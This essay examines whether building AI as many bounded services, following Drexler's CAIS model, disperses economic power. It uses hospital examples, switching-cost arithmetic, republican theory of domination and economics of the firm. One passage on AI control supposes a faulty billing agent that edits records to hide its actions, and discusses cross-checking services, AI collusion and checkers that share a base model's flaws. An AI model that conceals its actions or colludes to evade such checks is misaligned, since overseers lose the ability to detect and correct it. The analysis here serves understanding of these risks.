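# Does building AI as many separate services prevent concentration of power?

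## The services model and what it says about concentration

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of what very capable artificial intelligence might look like. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of systems, each of which does a bounded job when someone asks for it. The collection as a whole can be good at everything without any single system having to be. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had imagined a single machine with goals of its own.

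Drexler wrote mainly about safety, because a world of bounded services seems less likely to produce a machine that takes over. Some readers have also concluded that if AI arrives as many separate services, no single company or government should end up with most of the power. That conclusion requires a further assumption that is not part of the services model.

### What a service is

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task or range of tasks on request, whoever built or owns it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a conference talk with the same title as the later report, Drexler (2018) described a service as doing something that somebody supposedly wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources. Image recognition and web search are services. So are parts that nobody buys separately, such as the perception and planning services in a self-driving car, which serve other components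 of the same car.

The word "service" describes what a system does and leaves open how it works inside. Drexler took this approach from software engineering, where programmers first decide what behaviour they want and then look for a combination of parts that produces it. Some of those parts only coordinate the others.

Drexler's clearest example is translation. In the talk he describes a translation system as a mathematical function from character string to character string. To translate a chemistry textbook well, the system should know chemistry, and for other books it helps to understand history or human motives. Its knowledge could grow until it passed that of any human scholar, and it would still take in a text, return a translation and stop. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, they push it to use computation only on the translation. Drexler concludes that enormous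 knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. This argument about what training rewards isn't a proof, but it does show that being superintelligent and having plans of its own are separate properties of a system.

### How services add up to general intelligence

A collection of translators and image classifiers is not a general intelligence, because there will always be some task for which nobody has built a service. Drexler addresses this by including services that develop new services. When a request arrives that no existing system can meet, these development services interpret it, ask for clarification and suggest an implementation. They then build and test the new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. "Comprehensive" in CAIS refers to this breadth of tasks, as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do any task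 a person can.

Drexler argues that machines could do the work of developing AI. Suppose that advances in AI let people automate all human tasks, bit by bit. The AI research tasks that still need people are human tasks, so advances in AI would automate those as well. The argument depends entirely on the first step, which he labels a hypothesis. His evidence at the time was modest, consisting of systems that searched for better neural network designs or training settings within search spaces that people had defined. He expected human insight to remain necessary for some time.

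The older picture goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked through a version in which one system improves itself and acts in the world on its own goals. Drexler keeps the feedback loop but does not assume that one system improves itself. Developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips are different jobs, and none of them requires a system that is competent at everything. Developers add better tools to the stock they draw on, so the stock improves without any one tool, such as the translation system, redesigning itself. Drexler thinks many agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, will be useful, but in his picture they are products of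 the research process and do not drive it.

Critics dispute whether hard tasks divide this neatly. Suppose for now that they do.

The argument about power requires three terms that the AI industry has since adopted. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once at high cost and then adapts to many tasks. A provider is an organisation that supplies AI models, or the computing power to run them, to others. An orchestrator is software that takes a user's request, splits it into tasks and chooses which services perform them.

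*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that builds on Drexler's model, gives an example of an orchestrator at work. A user wants a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code on them to find trends, and Agent A writes the summary. No single agent could have produced the report. The example clearly divides capability among the agents, but it doesn't specify who owns them. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage of such groups that the agents may all be copies of one base model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. If these agents were such copies, one company might supply all four.

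### From many services to dispersed power

Written out, the hopeful inference has three lines:

1. AI capability comes from many services, each with a bounded task.
2. Many bounded services need no single controller.
3. Therefore power stays dispersed.

People rarely state this claim so baldly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about the Foresight Institute's work on futures with many centres of power, comes closest. It describes CAIS as a model that "achieves decentralization through specialization and interoperability", though in a checklist of open questions that the author calls highly speculative. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson also moves from separate services to separate owners in passing. Summarising Drexler's report, he writes that powerful AI is safer when broken into many specific services, "often supplied by separate firms". That phrase is a claim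 about ownership, and the rest of the sentence doesn't support it. Hanson himself goes on to list things that make technology firms large, none of which depends on how engineers split up a task: incentives to form patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes that fall on exchanges between firms but not within them.

The problem is the step from the second line to the third. The first two lines are about design, and they hold if no one system has to plan and supervise everything. The third is about people and organisations. It depends on who owns the services, who pays for the computing and who can refuse whose terms, which the first two lines don't cover. A smaller problem is that "need no single controller" is weaker than "have no single controller". The same search and coding services could run under separate owners or in one company's data centre under one price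 list, with no change to the code. Dividing work among specialists is compatible with central control, as in an army, where a general has power over thousands of them.

A valid version of the argument would need a further premise, such as that separate parties will own the services and each will be able to do without any one of the others. That may turn out to be true, but an argument for it has to address costs, contracts and rivals.

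Recent writers who follow Drexler seem to partly recognise this. Tomašev and colleagues describe a future AGI as a mature, decentralised economy of agents, yet their safeguards include taxes on excessive accumulation of computing or power, which would seem unnecessary if the architecture kept power dispersed by itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which also draws on Drexler, includes fully automated corporations among the forms that a group of cooperating agents might take, so many agents could still make up a single firm. The line "Power must check power" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) is an instruction to people who design institutions, and it would be pointless if having many agents were enough to produce those checks.

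### What Drexler claims about centralisation

Drexler does not assert the disputed step. He comes closest in section 33 of the report, where he expects the capacity for AI research and development to be distributed widely. He is responding there to an old thought experiment in which researchers keep a superintelligent machine locked in a "box", and he argues that the world outside will contain far more AI capability than any single system inside. That could be true even if one firm owned much of the capability outside. In the same passage he writes that access to large-scale machine resources will be critical to competitive performance, which if anything suggests fewer competitors.

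In Section 34, Drexler argues that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. When he wrote, many independent groups in companies and universities did the research, and he thinks automation could leave that arrangement in place. But research tools also speed up the development of better research tools. If one group keeps its tools private, its rivals do not get the speed-up, and the faster the whole process runs, the more a given head start matters. Wide gaps could then open between competing groups, in effect centralising strong capabilities in the leader. Even without such a runaway, he expects continued automation to increase the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. Elsewhere in the report, he says that pooling information from many deployed systems can favour centralised development.

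Drexler writes that organisational centralisation, the integration of the tool chain and the architecture of the tasks are "distinct considerations, and only loosely coupled". One company could run ten thousand narrow services, and all-purpose agents could be spread across thousands of companies, so you can infer little about the number of owners from the architecture.

He says this to show that an organisation that pulls far ahead would still do its research as a set of separate tasks, and would not be driven to build a self-improving agent. But if AI services would stay separate under centralised ownership, building AI that way cannot be counted on to prevent such ownership.

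"Loosely" still implies some connection. A clear boundary between two services makes it technically possible for an outsider to supply one of them, which a single undivided system does not allow. Drexler also treats the distribution of capabilities as something policy could influence. Governments might favour centralisation because it gives them a point of control, or they might want complementary capabilities split between organisations that then depend on one another and can see into one another's work. He gives no way to tell which outcome is more likely. Section 34 is less than two pages long and contains no numbers. It does not estimate how fast progress must be before a gap becomes decisive, or how long a leader could keep its tools to itself. This makes the section thin as a forecast, but it does establish what the model claims.

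At the 2018 talk, someone asked Drexler whether the technology giants could be trusted with alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that he worries less about that than about whether the organisations themselves are aligned with general goals. Someone else asked whether a state could take over the world using only services. "Maybe so," he said, adding that other actors would presumably have comparable technology and that the attempt would be very risky. That reassurance depends on rivals keeping up, which the wide gaps described in section 34 would rule out.

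In the report, Drexler argues that bounded services would gain nothing from gathering resources or preserving themselves, but that the human organisations using them would naturally pursue these goals eagerly. On this account, building AI as services does not reduce its owners' ambition.

### Drexler's later writing

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, recommends it warmly in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He also lists important questions that Drexler says little about. One is how concentrated the economy is likely to become, and when, as the growing size of models leaves few organisations able to afford to compete. He adds in a footnote that Drexler sometimes touches on several of the missing topics, but they are not his central focus.

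*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's synthesis of twenty-seven articles he wrote over two years, supports Cotton-Barratt. Drexler argues that the industry has moved towards his view, with systems of many components now dominant and orchestration central. He models the steering of such systems on how human institutions run large projects. Teams propose competing plans, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out bounded tasks on set budgets, and monitors report problems. He writes that spacecraft reach the Moon this way without a unified agent controlling the whole. The example illustrates dispersed planning well, but somebody in the organisation still picks the plan and hands out the money. Drexler does not discuss how many such organisations there would be or what it would take to start a new one.

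He comes closest to discussing concentration when he argues that, if AI could multiply total resources a thousandfold, the difference between capturing 50% and 90% would matter much less than making sure the growth happens. In a footnote, he assumes that value rises with the logarithm of resources. For an actor with half of today's total, keeping that share after a thousandfold increase adds ln 1000, or about 6.9 units of value. Raising the share to 90% adds another ln 1.8, or about 0.6. A gamble on the larger share would therefore need about a 92% chance of success to be worth taking, even if failure merely left the actor where it is today.

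That is a decent argument against staking everything on dominance. It does not show that shares will be equal, and the same footnote limits it to a single large move. Market shares mostly change in small steps, one contract at a time, and a firm that grows this way never has to risk everything.

The calculation also treats a share as a quantity of goods to enjoy. In the example, an actor that slips from 50% to 10% still ends up two hundred times richer than before, but it now faces a rival nine times its size. Drexler grants that abundance does not guarantee security. He replies that someone with vast resources is no threat to you until they use them against you, and he puts his hopes in verification and defensive technology. Those might stop an attack, but they would do little to protect a customer from its only possible supplier, which could simply raise its prices.

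## Dispersed agency, dispersed ownership and the power to refuse

People tend to use "decentralised" for three separate things: dispersed agency, dispersed ownership and the power to refuse. Agency is dispersed when no single AI system plans and acts across all tasks. Ownership is dispersed when the systems, and the income and control rights attached to them, belong to many independent parties. The power to refuse is the ability to decline another party's terms without serious hardship, because a usable alternative exists. A customer with that power can leave a supplier that raises its prices. Whether it can do so is a separate question from how many AI systems it uses or how many companies own them.

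The services model is about agency and leaves the other two open.

### One hospital, three arrangements

Suppose a hospital uses five AI services. One ranks arriving patients by urgency (triage), one reads scans, one schedules staff and operating theatres, one prepares bills, and one checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Each does its job on request, and none supervises the others.

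The hospital might buy these services from five separate vendors that all built their products on the same foundation model, rented from one supplier. It might buy them all from one vendor that trained a separate model for each job. Or it might use five vendors with unrelated models and have already tested a substitute for each service on its own patients' data.

| Arrangement | Who plans | Who earns | Who can say no |
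|---|---|---|---|
| Five vendors on one supplier's model | Hospital staff | The vendors, after paying the supplier | The hospital to any one vendor; nobody easily to the supplier |
| One vendor with five separate models | Hospital staff | The vendor | The vendor; the hospital only if it can replace what it loses |
| Five vendors with tested substitutes | Hospital staff | The vendors and their various suppliers | The hospital, to any of them |

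The "who plans" column is the same all the way down, although the hospital is far more exposed in some rows than in others.

The hospital could replace all five services with one all-purpose agent and still be safe from the agent's seller if half a dozen rival firms offered agents that worked equally well. Ownership would then be dispersed and refusal easy, even though agency was not dispersed. A hospital with a single vendor can also retain the power to refuse by keeping enough radiologists, pharmacists and clerks to do the work themselves.

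### What a refusal costs

"Bearable cost" is vague, but a simple measure makes it more definite:

loss from refusal = (value of the current service − value of the best alternative) + cost of switching

Value here means what the service is worth to the hospital after it has paid the bill. Suppose that over a one-year contract the imaging service is worth $100,000, the best alternative is worth $85,000, and switching costs $10,000. The hospital's loss from leaving is then $15,000 + $10,000 = $25,000. It would do better to stay if the vendor demanded an extra $20,000, but better to leave if the vendor demanded an extra $30,000. The vendor can therefore extract at most an extra $25,000, whether as money, worse support or rights over the hospital's data.

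The vendor may get much less than 25, because it doesn't know the hospital's figures and loses a customer if it guesses too high. Losing one customer matters a lot to a start-up with two clients, but very little to a company that serves thousands of hospitals.

The loss also depends on the period, because the quality gap recurs every year while the hospital pays for switching only once. Over five years the loss is 5 × 15 + 10 = 85, or 17 a year, so a customer that plans further ahead is harder to exploit.

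All of this assumes that the substitute starts on the day the old service stops. Suppose the vendor cuts the hospital off without warning and the substitute takes three months to install. The hospital also loses a quarter of the year's 85, about 21, which raises its total loss to about 46. Even that is probably too low for some services, because one night without triage in an emergency department can do far more harm than its share of the year would suggest. If the contract requires three months' notice, the hospital can install the substitute while the old service still runs, and the loss falls back to about 25. Testing substitutes in advance helps for the same reason.

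Several refusals at once are worse than the same refusals spread over time. If all five services have the figures above, and the vendors refuse one at a time, years apart, with a substitute ready each time, the hospital loses 5 × 25 = 125 in all. Suppose instead that the vendors share a model supplier, which cuts all of them off in the same week. The substitutes may well run on that supplier's model too. If the best remaining alternative is staff working by hand, worth perhaps 40 per service, each loss becomes 60 + 10 = 70 and the total 350. Even if good substitutes remain, the hospital's technicians may be able to install only one a month. The first service would then be down for one month and the last for five, for a total of fifteen months of lost service, compared with five if the refusals had come separately.

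A single owner has more bargaining power than separate vendors, even when the losses from withdrawing each service simply add up. Suppose a vendor wants the hospital's patient records for training, and handing them over would mean a loss of 60 for the hospital. None of five independent vendors could force it to do so, because the hospital would rather lose one service, a loss of 25. A vendor that can withdraw all five services threatens a loss of 125, and the hospital gives in unless the law or its contract protects it.

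The formula also misses the power of a supplier that all the vendors share. If that supplier raises its price and each vendor passes on 20, the current imaging service falls in value from 100 to 80 and the alternative from 85 to 65. The hospital is 20 worse off but has no more reason to switch, because the gap is still 15 and the loss from refusal is still 25. The ceiling applies only to a party the hospital can leave. To find out what the supplier can extract, one has to recalculate the loss with alternatives that don't use its model. Market-share indices that count only the vendors would also miss the supplier's power.

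### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He thought political scientists overlooked exit, because they studied protest and lobbying and treated acquiescence as the only alternative, although a union member with bad leaders can also quit. He also thought economists paid too little attention to what people can achieve by staying and objecting.

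Hirschman generally assumed that a customer loses almost nothing by leaving (exit), unless loyalty makes them reluctant, and that complaining (voice) takes time and effort. The reverse may well be true for a hospital that has integrated an imaging service into its records system, since sending a complaint takes an afternoon and leaving means a loss of 25. The loss from refusal is in effect what the customer gives up by exiting, and when it is high the customer has to rely on voice.

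A complaint is usually more effective when the person making it could leave, so being able to leave easily strengthens complaints up to a point. It can also weaken them, because the people most likely to push for change may leave. When parents who are unhappy with a public school move their children elsewhere, those who care most about quality often go first, and the school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. Similarly, large teaching hospitals with their own engineers can switch AI suppliers cheaply, and if they do, small hospitals that can't afford to follow could be left to argue with the supplier by themselves.

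Alex Chalmers, in an essay that Belshaw excerpts in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, puts his hopes mainly in professional bodies, academic institutions and open-source communities. He wants them to govern how people use AI in their own fields, so that AI companies have to satisfy many authorities at once. A college of radiologists could, for example, set terms for imaging software that no single hospital could insist on. But Chalmers concedes that no such arrangement undoes concentration among the few companies that make the most powerful models. The radiologists can put pressure on a supplier, but they can't replace its model if it withdraws access.

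### The kindly supplier

Suppose the sole supplier has never raised its prices or cut anyone off, and its managers want the hospital to do well. The hospital still stands to lose 350, but this isn't obviously wrong.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of neo-republicanism, would find something wrong. Neo-republicanism takes political liberty to be "non-domination or independence from arbitrary power", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By Pettit's 1997 definition, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes, one agent dominates another if it has power over it, in particular "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis", even if it never uses that power.

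Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches this view through two rival theories. In the first, which he takes from Thomas Hobbes, you are unfree only when something prevents you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin held that in a free choice every door must be open, including those you don't want to go through. Pettit accepts this and adds a doorkeeper, who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. You walk through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control. Roman republicans, he writes, saw the same thing in the case of a slave with a kind master, who is still a slave even if the master never beats him. His modern examples include an employee whose employer may lawfully fire them at will, and he accepts that the dominating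 party can be a company.

Interference in his sense includes penalizing an option as well as cutting off service, because a penalty replaces the option with a worse one. If the supplier charges the hospital an extra 20 to keep its records private, the hospital has lost the option of keeping them private without the extra charge.

The opposing view starts from Berlin, for whom the damage comes from the interference itself. Pettit also names Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as defenders of a narrower view, on which only prevention makes a choice unfree. The objection is that a power the supplier never uses takes nothing from the hospital. The hospital with the kindly supplier treats as many patients as the one with five tested substitutes, and it saves the cost of the tests. It can also estimate the risk that the supplier will change. A 2% chance each year of losing 350 is an expected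 loss of 7 a year, which the hospital can compare with the cost of keeping substitutes ready. The critic thinks this calculation leaves nothing further for "domination" to describe.

Pettit replies that if only actual interference counted, people could become free by flattering those with power over them. IEET's *Freedom*, a discussion of his work from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, retells his example from Mary Wollstonecraft, who described wives ingratiating themselves with husbands who had legal authority over them. A hospital could likewise praise its supplier in public, keep quiet about its errors and offer data before anyone asks. The critics answer that a hospital that must flatter its supplier is already unable to both criticise it and keep its service. A theory of prevention can count the loss of that combination without appealing to standby power.

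The two camps therefore agree about more cases than it first appears, and still disagree only about the supplier who would truly not mind criticism. The critics seem to be right that the expected loss is the sensible figure for the hospital's budget. But the 2% partly depends on the supplier. New managers, a takeover or a bad year could raise it to 30%, and the hospital would have no say. Anyone asking where power lies, rather than how much harm it has done so far, has to count the standby power on either theory.

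Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, greater when the stronger party can interfere with little difficulty or danger to itself. A court that would enforce the contract therefore reduces domination even if switching costs stay the same. The loss from refusal measures only what the supplier could do to the hospital, not how difficult or risky it would be for the supplier to do it. Pettit's theory also concerns the freedom of persons, whereas a hospital is an organisation. If its dependence matters morally, it presumably matters through its patients and staff.

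### Owning a company without controlling it

The hospital table lists vendors as earners, as if each company were one person. In their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means explained why this is a mistake. In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, they distinguish having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it, and acting for it. Most farmers combined all three roles. The nineteenth-century factory owner kept the interest and the power but hired managers to act for the business. In the large corporation, shareholders kept the interest but lost most of the power.

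Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had tried to measure how far this separation had gone. He defined control as the practical power to choose the board of directors, and classified the 200 largest American corporations at the end of 1929 by who held it. Managers with no important shareholding controlled 44% of the corporations, which held 58% of the group's wealth. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one per cent of its stock. In other companies, an investor with a relatively small stake held control through a chain of holding companies, each owning just enough of the next to control it. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads, with assets of over two billion dollars, through an investment of less than twenty million. Means admitted that many of his classifications were only "careful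 guesses".

Control without ownership matters because the people in control may want something different from what the owners want. Berle and Means imagine a group that owns 60% of a corporation and makes $1 million at the corporation's expense by selling it property. As shareholders, the group bears $600,000 of the loss, so it comes out $400,000 ahead at the other shareholders' expense. Its net gain would be larger if it controlled the corporation with a smaller holding.

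Historians have since disputed how typical this was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, survey that literature and accept that the pattern was never uniform, but still consider the separation an appropriate reference point for American companies. Tsuk (2005) points out that corporate lawyers remember the book for the separation, not for drawing attention to corporate power. The book's concern with corporate power is at least as relevant to AI services as the separation is.

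Suppose the hospital's single vendor is a public company with a million small shareholders, including the hospital's own nurses through their pension fund. The income is widely spread, but a few executives still decide whether to withdraw the triage service, and the nurses' shares don't help them resist that decision. Dispersed ownership disperses power only if it includes control rights. A chain of holding companies could also put five apparently independent vendors under common control.

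Control can also exist without any ownership. Means gives the example of a bank that dictates policy to a company heavily in debt to it, and adds that suppliers and customers can hold considerable control. The model supplier in the first arrangement may be in the bank's position. It owns no part of the five vendors, but if none of them can do without its model, it can tell them what to charge or which customers to serve.

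### What dispersed agency does achieve

Dispersing agency still helps against a different danger, that of an AI system acting on its own plans. In the blog post *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher asks who rules the "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used for advanced AI. The ruler might be the company that owns the data centre, or it might be the AI. The researcher wants neither to have a monopoly on intelligence. Building AI as services bears mainly on the danger of rule by the AI.

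Suppose the hospital's billing system has a faulty objective and tries to maximise revenue regardless of the harm. It can send wrong bills. An all-purpose agent with the same fault could also fill the operating theatres with profitable patients, move others down the triage list and edit the records that would reveal what it had done. When the services are separate, staff can limit what each one sees and does, and can use one to check another. Drexler counts such adversarial checks among the advantages of the services model. He also argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. In his view, these measures mitigate the problem of controlling advanced AI but don't solve it, and more study is needed of when a set of services might start to behave like an agent.

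The hospital's arrangements rank differently on this danger. Five vendors using one supplier's model may all inherit the same flaw, and a checker built on that model could miss the errors it is meant to catch. One vendor with five separately trained models is probably safer in this respect, even though a single company owns everything.

That company can still give all five services a common purpose. Its executives could tell triage, scheduling and billing to favour well-insured patients, and each service would do its bounded part because none has aims that conflict with the instruction. Clerks and nurses given the same instruction might object, tell a newspaper or resign, and the executives would have to take that into account.

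## How large the efficient AI system and the efficient firm are

Whether hospitals end up with one AI vendor or five will depend largely on which is cheaper to supply. It matters both how many tasks a single model should cover and how many services a single firm should own. Drexler treats these as only loosely connected, though people often associate a broad model with a broad company.

### The case for specialised models

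In section 38 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler starts with how people already organise difficult work. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can train separately because accountancy hardly depends on organic chemistry. They also work separately, each using mostly their own information, and the managers who coordinate them need to know only a little of what each specialist knows. Drexler expects AI to follow the same pattern, with components trained separately on loosely connected bodies of knowledge and a system that coordinates them.

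Drexler thinks that if a developer put everything into one opaque system, the division of labour would reappear inside it, where it would be hard to see. His best evidence is a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, or "experts", chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts started with the same design and came to specialise during training in particular features of wording and meaning. This arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

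The example shows that specialisation can help even within a task that looks indivisible, but it is much weaker support for separate services. Shazeer's team trained the experts together, and none of them is useful outside the system, so no rival could sell a better version of an individual expert.

### The case for unified models

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, draws the opposite lesson from machine learning. He thinks systems trained end to end, on the final result, work better than systems assembled from separately designed parts.

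A structured speech translation service might use one model to turn sound into text and another to translate the text. The text doesn't record the speaker's tone, so the second model can't distinguish a sarcastic remark from a sincere one. A single model trained on recordings and finished translations can keep any information that improves the translation. Shah says computer vision and language processing had already shifted from structured systems to single models, and robotics seemed to be doing the same. He expects services to come first because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expects a unified agent to overtake them at most tasks once somebody can build one.

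Another critic in Hanson's post points out that many services may need the same faculties. A model that reads scans and a separate model that writes discharge letters must each learn medical vocabulary and something about how diseases progress. The same critic doubts that hard tasks divide neatly into parts, and thinks that requiring people to understand every connection between the parts would make the whole system uncompetitive.

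The blogger Peter McCluskey is less sure of either side. Modularity helps ordinary programmers because they can change one part without rereading the rest, but he thinks it matters less in machine learning. He also worries that Drexler's approach would be slower, because people would break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower ones and check each of them. He guesses this might delay a cure by anything from hours to months. He hasn't found a realistic case in which the delay would push people strongly towards a unified agent, though he finds the cancer example uncomfortably close.

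Hanson replies that the critics read too much into a few years of research. Newer learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but even the best have a lot of it, and he expects systems of much wider scope to need more. He may be right, but structure inside a model still wouldn't help a would-be competitor, because outsiders can't bid to provide the model's internal parts, just as they can't bid to run a company's departments.

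### What developers built

When Drexler wrote, separate networks recognised faces, translated French and played Go, and he thought it would be surprising if any single network design was best for all these tasks. He may still be right about that, but one foundation model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions well enough for companies to sell all four services. Shah and his fellow critics have turned out closer to the truth about the breadth of the underlying model.

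The reason is mostly economies of scope, the savings when one producer makes several different things instead of a separate producer making each. Suppose a narrow model costs $10 million to train, a general model costs $60 million, and adapting the general model to a task costs another $1 million. For three tasks, narrow models are cheaper, at $30 million against $63 million. For twenty tasks, they cost $200 million against $80 million. The general model is cheaper from the seventh task onwards. Each further task then adds only $1 million, so even a task far too small to justify its own model can have a service.

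The electricity needed to run a model, by contrast, favors smaller models. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours depending on the size of the model, a twentyfold range. It also estimates that using models already took 60–70% of AI's electricity in 2024, with training taking the rest. Using a large general model for a narrow task such as sorting hospital invoices therefore wastes electricity.

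A smaller model saves money overall only if it handles enough requests. Suppose a billing service handles 10 million requests a year, each costing 1 cent on the general model and a tenth of a cent on a small one that does the job equally well. The small model saves $90,000 a year, so if it costs $50,000 to make, it pays for itself in about seven months. With only 1 million requests a year, that would take more than five years, and somebody would probably have replaced the model by then. Firms would therefore probably use small models for common, predictable work and the general model for everything else.

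Even the small model often starts from a large one. A developer can have the general model answer many billing questions and then train the small model to imitate the answers. Other services run on the general model itself. The simplest way to make one is to write instructions ("you check prescriptions for dangerous combinations") and have the software add them to the start of every request. A developer can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of the task, or keep one copy of the large model in memory and load a small add-on for each customer. The customers then see products with different names, prices and support lines.

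*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI agents could affect markets, distinguishes companies that build their own foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that adapt other companies' models, such as Harvey, Sierra and Decagon. Harvey sells to lawyers, while Sierra and Decagon sell to customer-service departments. A law firm that buys from Harvey and an airline that buys from Sierra could still depend on the same foundation model.

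Drexler's picture is more accurate for finished products. Companies routinely combine a model with search tools, calculators and checks, creating the kind of many-part system he points to in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. But two components that look like different specialists may be the same model with different instructions.

### Why firms stop growing

Economies of scope favour using one model for many tasks. The firms that perform those tasks can still have different owners, since a developer can rent out its model and let other firms serve the lawyers and hospitals. Whether the developer prefers this depends on how costly such arrangements are. The economist Ronald Coase put these costs at the centre of his theory of the firm in 1937.

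Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate strangers. His answer was that using a market has costs beyond the price. Shahidi and colleagues list the work involved: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side complies. A firm avoids much of this work by hiring people and telling them what to do. But managers have limited attention, and each further activity is harder to direct well. The firm should therefore grow until organising one more activity inside costs as much as buying it outside.

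Some simple numbers help later on. Suppose an outside deal costs $50 in searching, bargaining and checking. Inside the firm, directing the first activity costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. The firm keeps taking on activities until the next one would cost $50 to direct, which happens at the 5,000th:

efficient number of activities = cost of an outside deal ÷ rate at which inside costs rise = $50 ÷ $0.01 = 5,000

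Real firms' cost curves are less simple than this, but the ratio of the two costs is still useful because the firm's size depends on both.

Hanson bases his reply to Drexler's critics on what economists call the "make or buy" choice. Making something yourself tends to be better if it has to fit closely with your main decisions, or if you can't write a good contract for it. A hospital can easily buy transcription, because anyone can check a transcript against the recording. But it might prefer to run its own system for allocating intensive-care beds, because the right answer changes hourly and no contract could list all the cases. Without such a reason, Hanson says, smaller units are usually more efficient.

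Hanson then cites a failed forecast by Marx and Engels, who expected a main monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. He says most scholars today don't believe that even unregulated firms would become huge. He thinks people who fear one giant AI system are making the same mistake, which he compares to the novice programmer's belief that it is easy to write a huge program without structure.

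This is a good reason not to assume giant firms by default, but I would not lean on it as heavily as Hanson does.

The record comes from economies with competition law, which the United States has had since 1890, so it can't show what unregulated firms would do. A firm that is small relative to the economy can still be the only supplier of something every hospital needs. Managers may also push a firm past its efficient size because they like running a bigger one, and they can do this easily when shareholders have little control.

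The history also comes from firms staffed by people. If those firms stopped growing because people are hard to manage, their history is weak evidence about firms that use mostly software.

### Workers who all want the same thing

Wei Dai makes that argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, begins with why firms benefit from growing. They can spread fixed costs over more customers, and some products improve as more people use them. Monopolists in different industries also gain by merging, because they can stop overcharging each other.

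Suppose, for example, that one firm owns the only good medical model, and another sells the only imaging product that uses it. If the product costs P thousand dollars, 100 − P hospitals buy it. Supplying the model costs its owner $20,000 per hospital, and the imaging firm has no costs besides what it pays for the model. When each firm sets its own most profitable price, the model's owner charges the imaging firm $60,000 per hospital, and the imaging firm charges hospitals $80,000. Twenty hospitals buy, and the two firms earn $1.2 million between them. A merged firm would charge hospitals $60,000, sell to forty of them and earn $1.6 million. The merger would leave hospitals facing one owner instead of two, but it would be hard to oppose on grounds of price because the owners and the hospitals would both gain.

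Dai weighs these advantages against the cost of coordinating people, which rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or obstruct each other, and a hundred form 4,950. A hierarchy spares most of those pairs from dealing with each other, but it creates another problem. Employees' aims differ from the firm's, so they hide mistakes and compete for credit, and the firm pays other employees to watch them. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the person someone else acts for. Companies tend to grow until these costs cancel the gains from size.

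If AI systems did all the work, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, most of the costs that come from conflicting aims would disappear. A manager could find out whether a project is failing by asking the system running it, which would have no career to protect. Dai concludes that firms could grow much larger, and sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

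Some countries might notice this and nationalise their productive resources, placing them under one AGI that answers to a leader or a small group. If this arrangement were more efficient, countries that refused it would fall behind.

As a commenter pointed out to Dai, Bostrom had already written that an AI system's parts need not have preferences of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. That would help a leading project stay efficient and keep its secrets. Replacing clerks and nurses with such a system would also remove people who might refuse an instruction to favour well-insured patients.

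Carl Shulman had looked at a similar case, organisations of whole brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Dai notes that such an organisation faces a trade-off. It can fill every job with copies of one loyal person, who will be bad at some jobs, or pick the best person for each job and accept that their values will differ. Copies of an AGI could probably both specialise and stay loyal. Fine-tuned versions of one foundation model come fairly close to this, if the fine-tuning doesn't change their goals.

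### Problems that loyalty does not solve

Shah found the argument compelling for human-level systems that do what one person intends, but he raised several doubts in his exchange with Dai. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he wanted something different from the company. Even perfectly loyal workers would have to find out what the others were doing.

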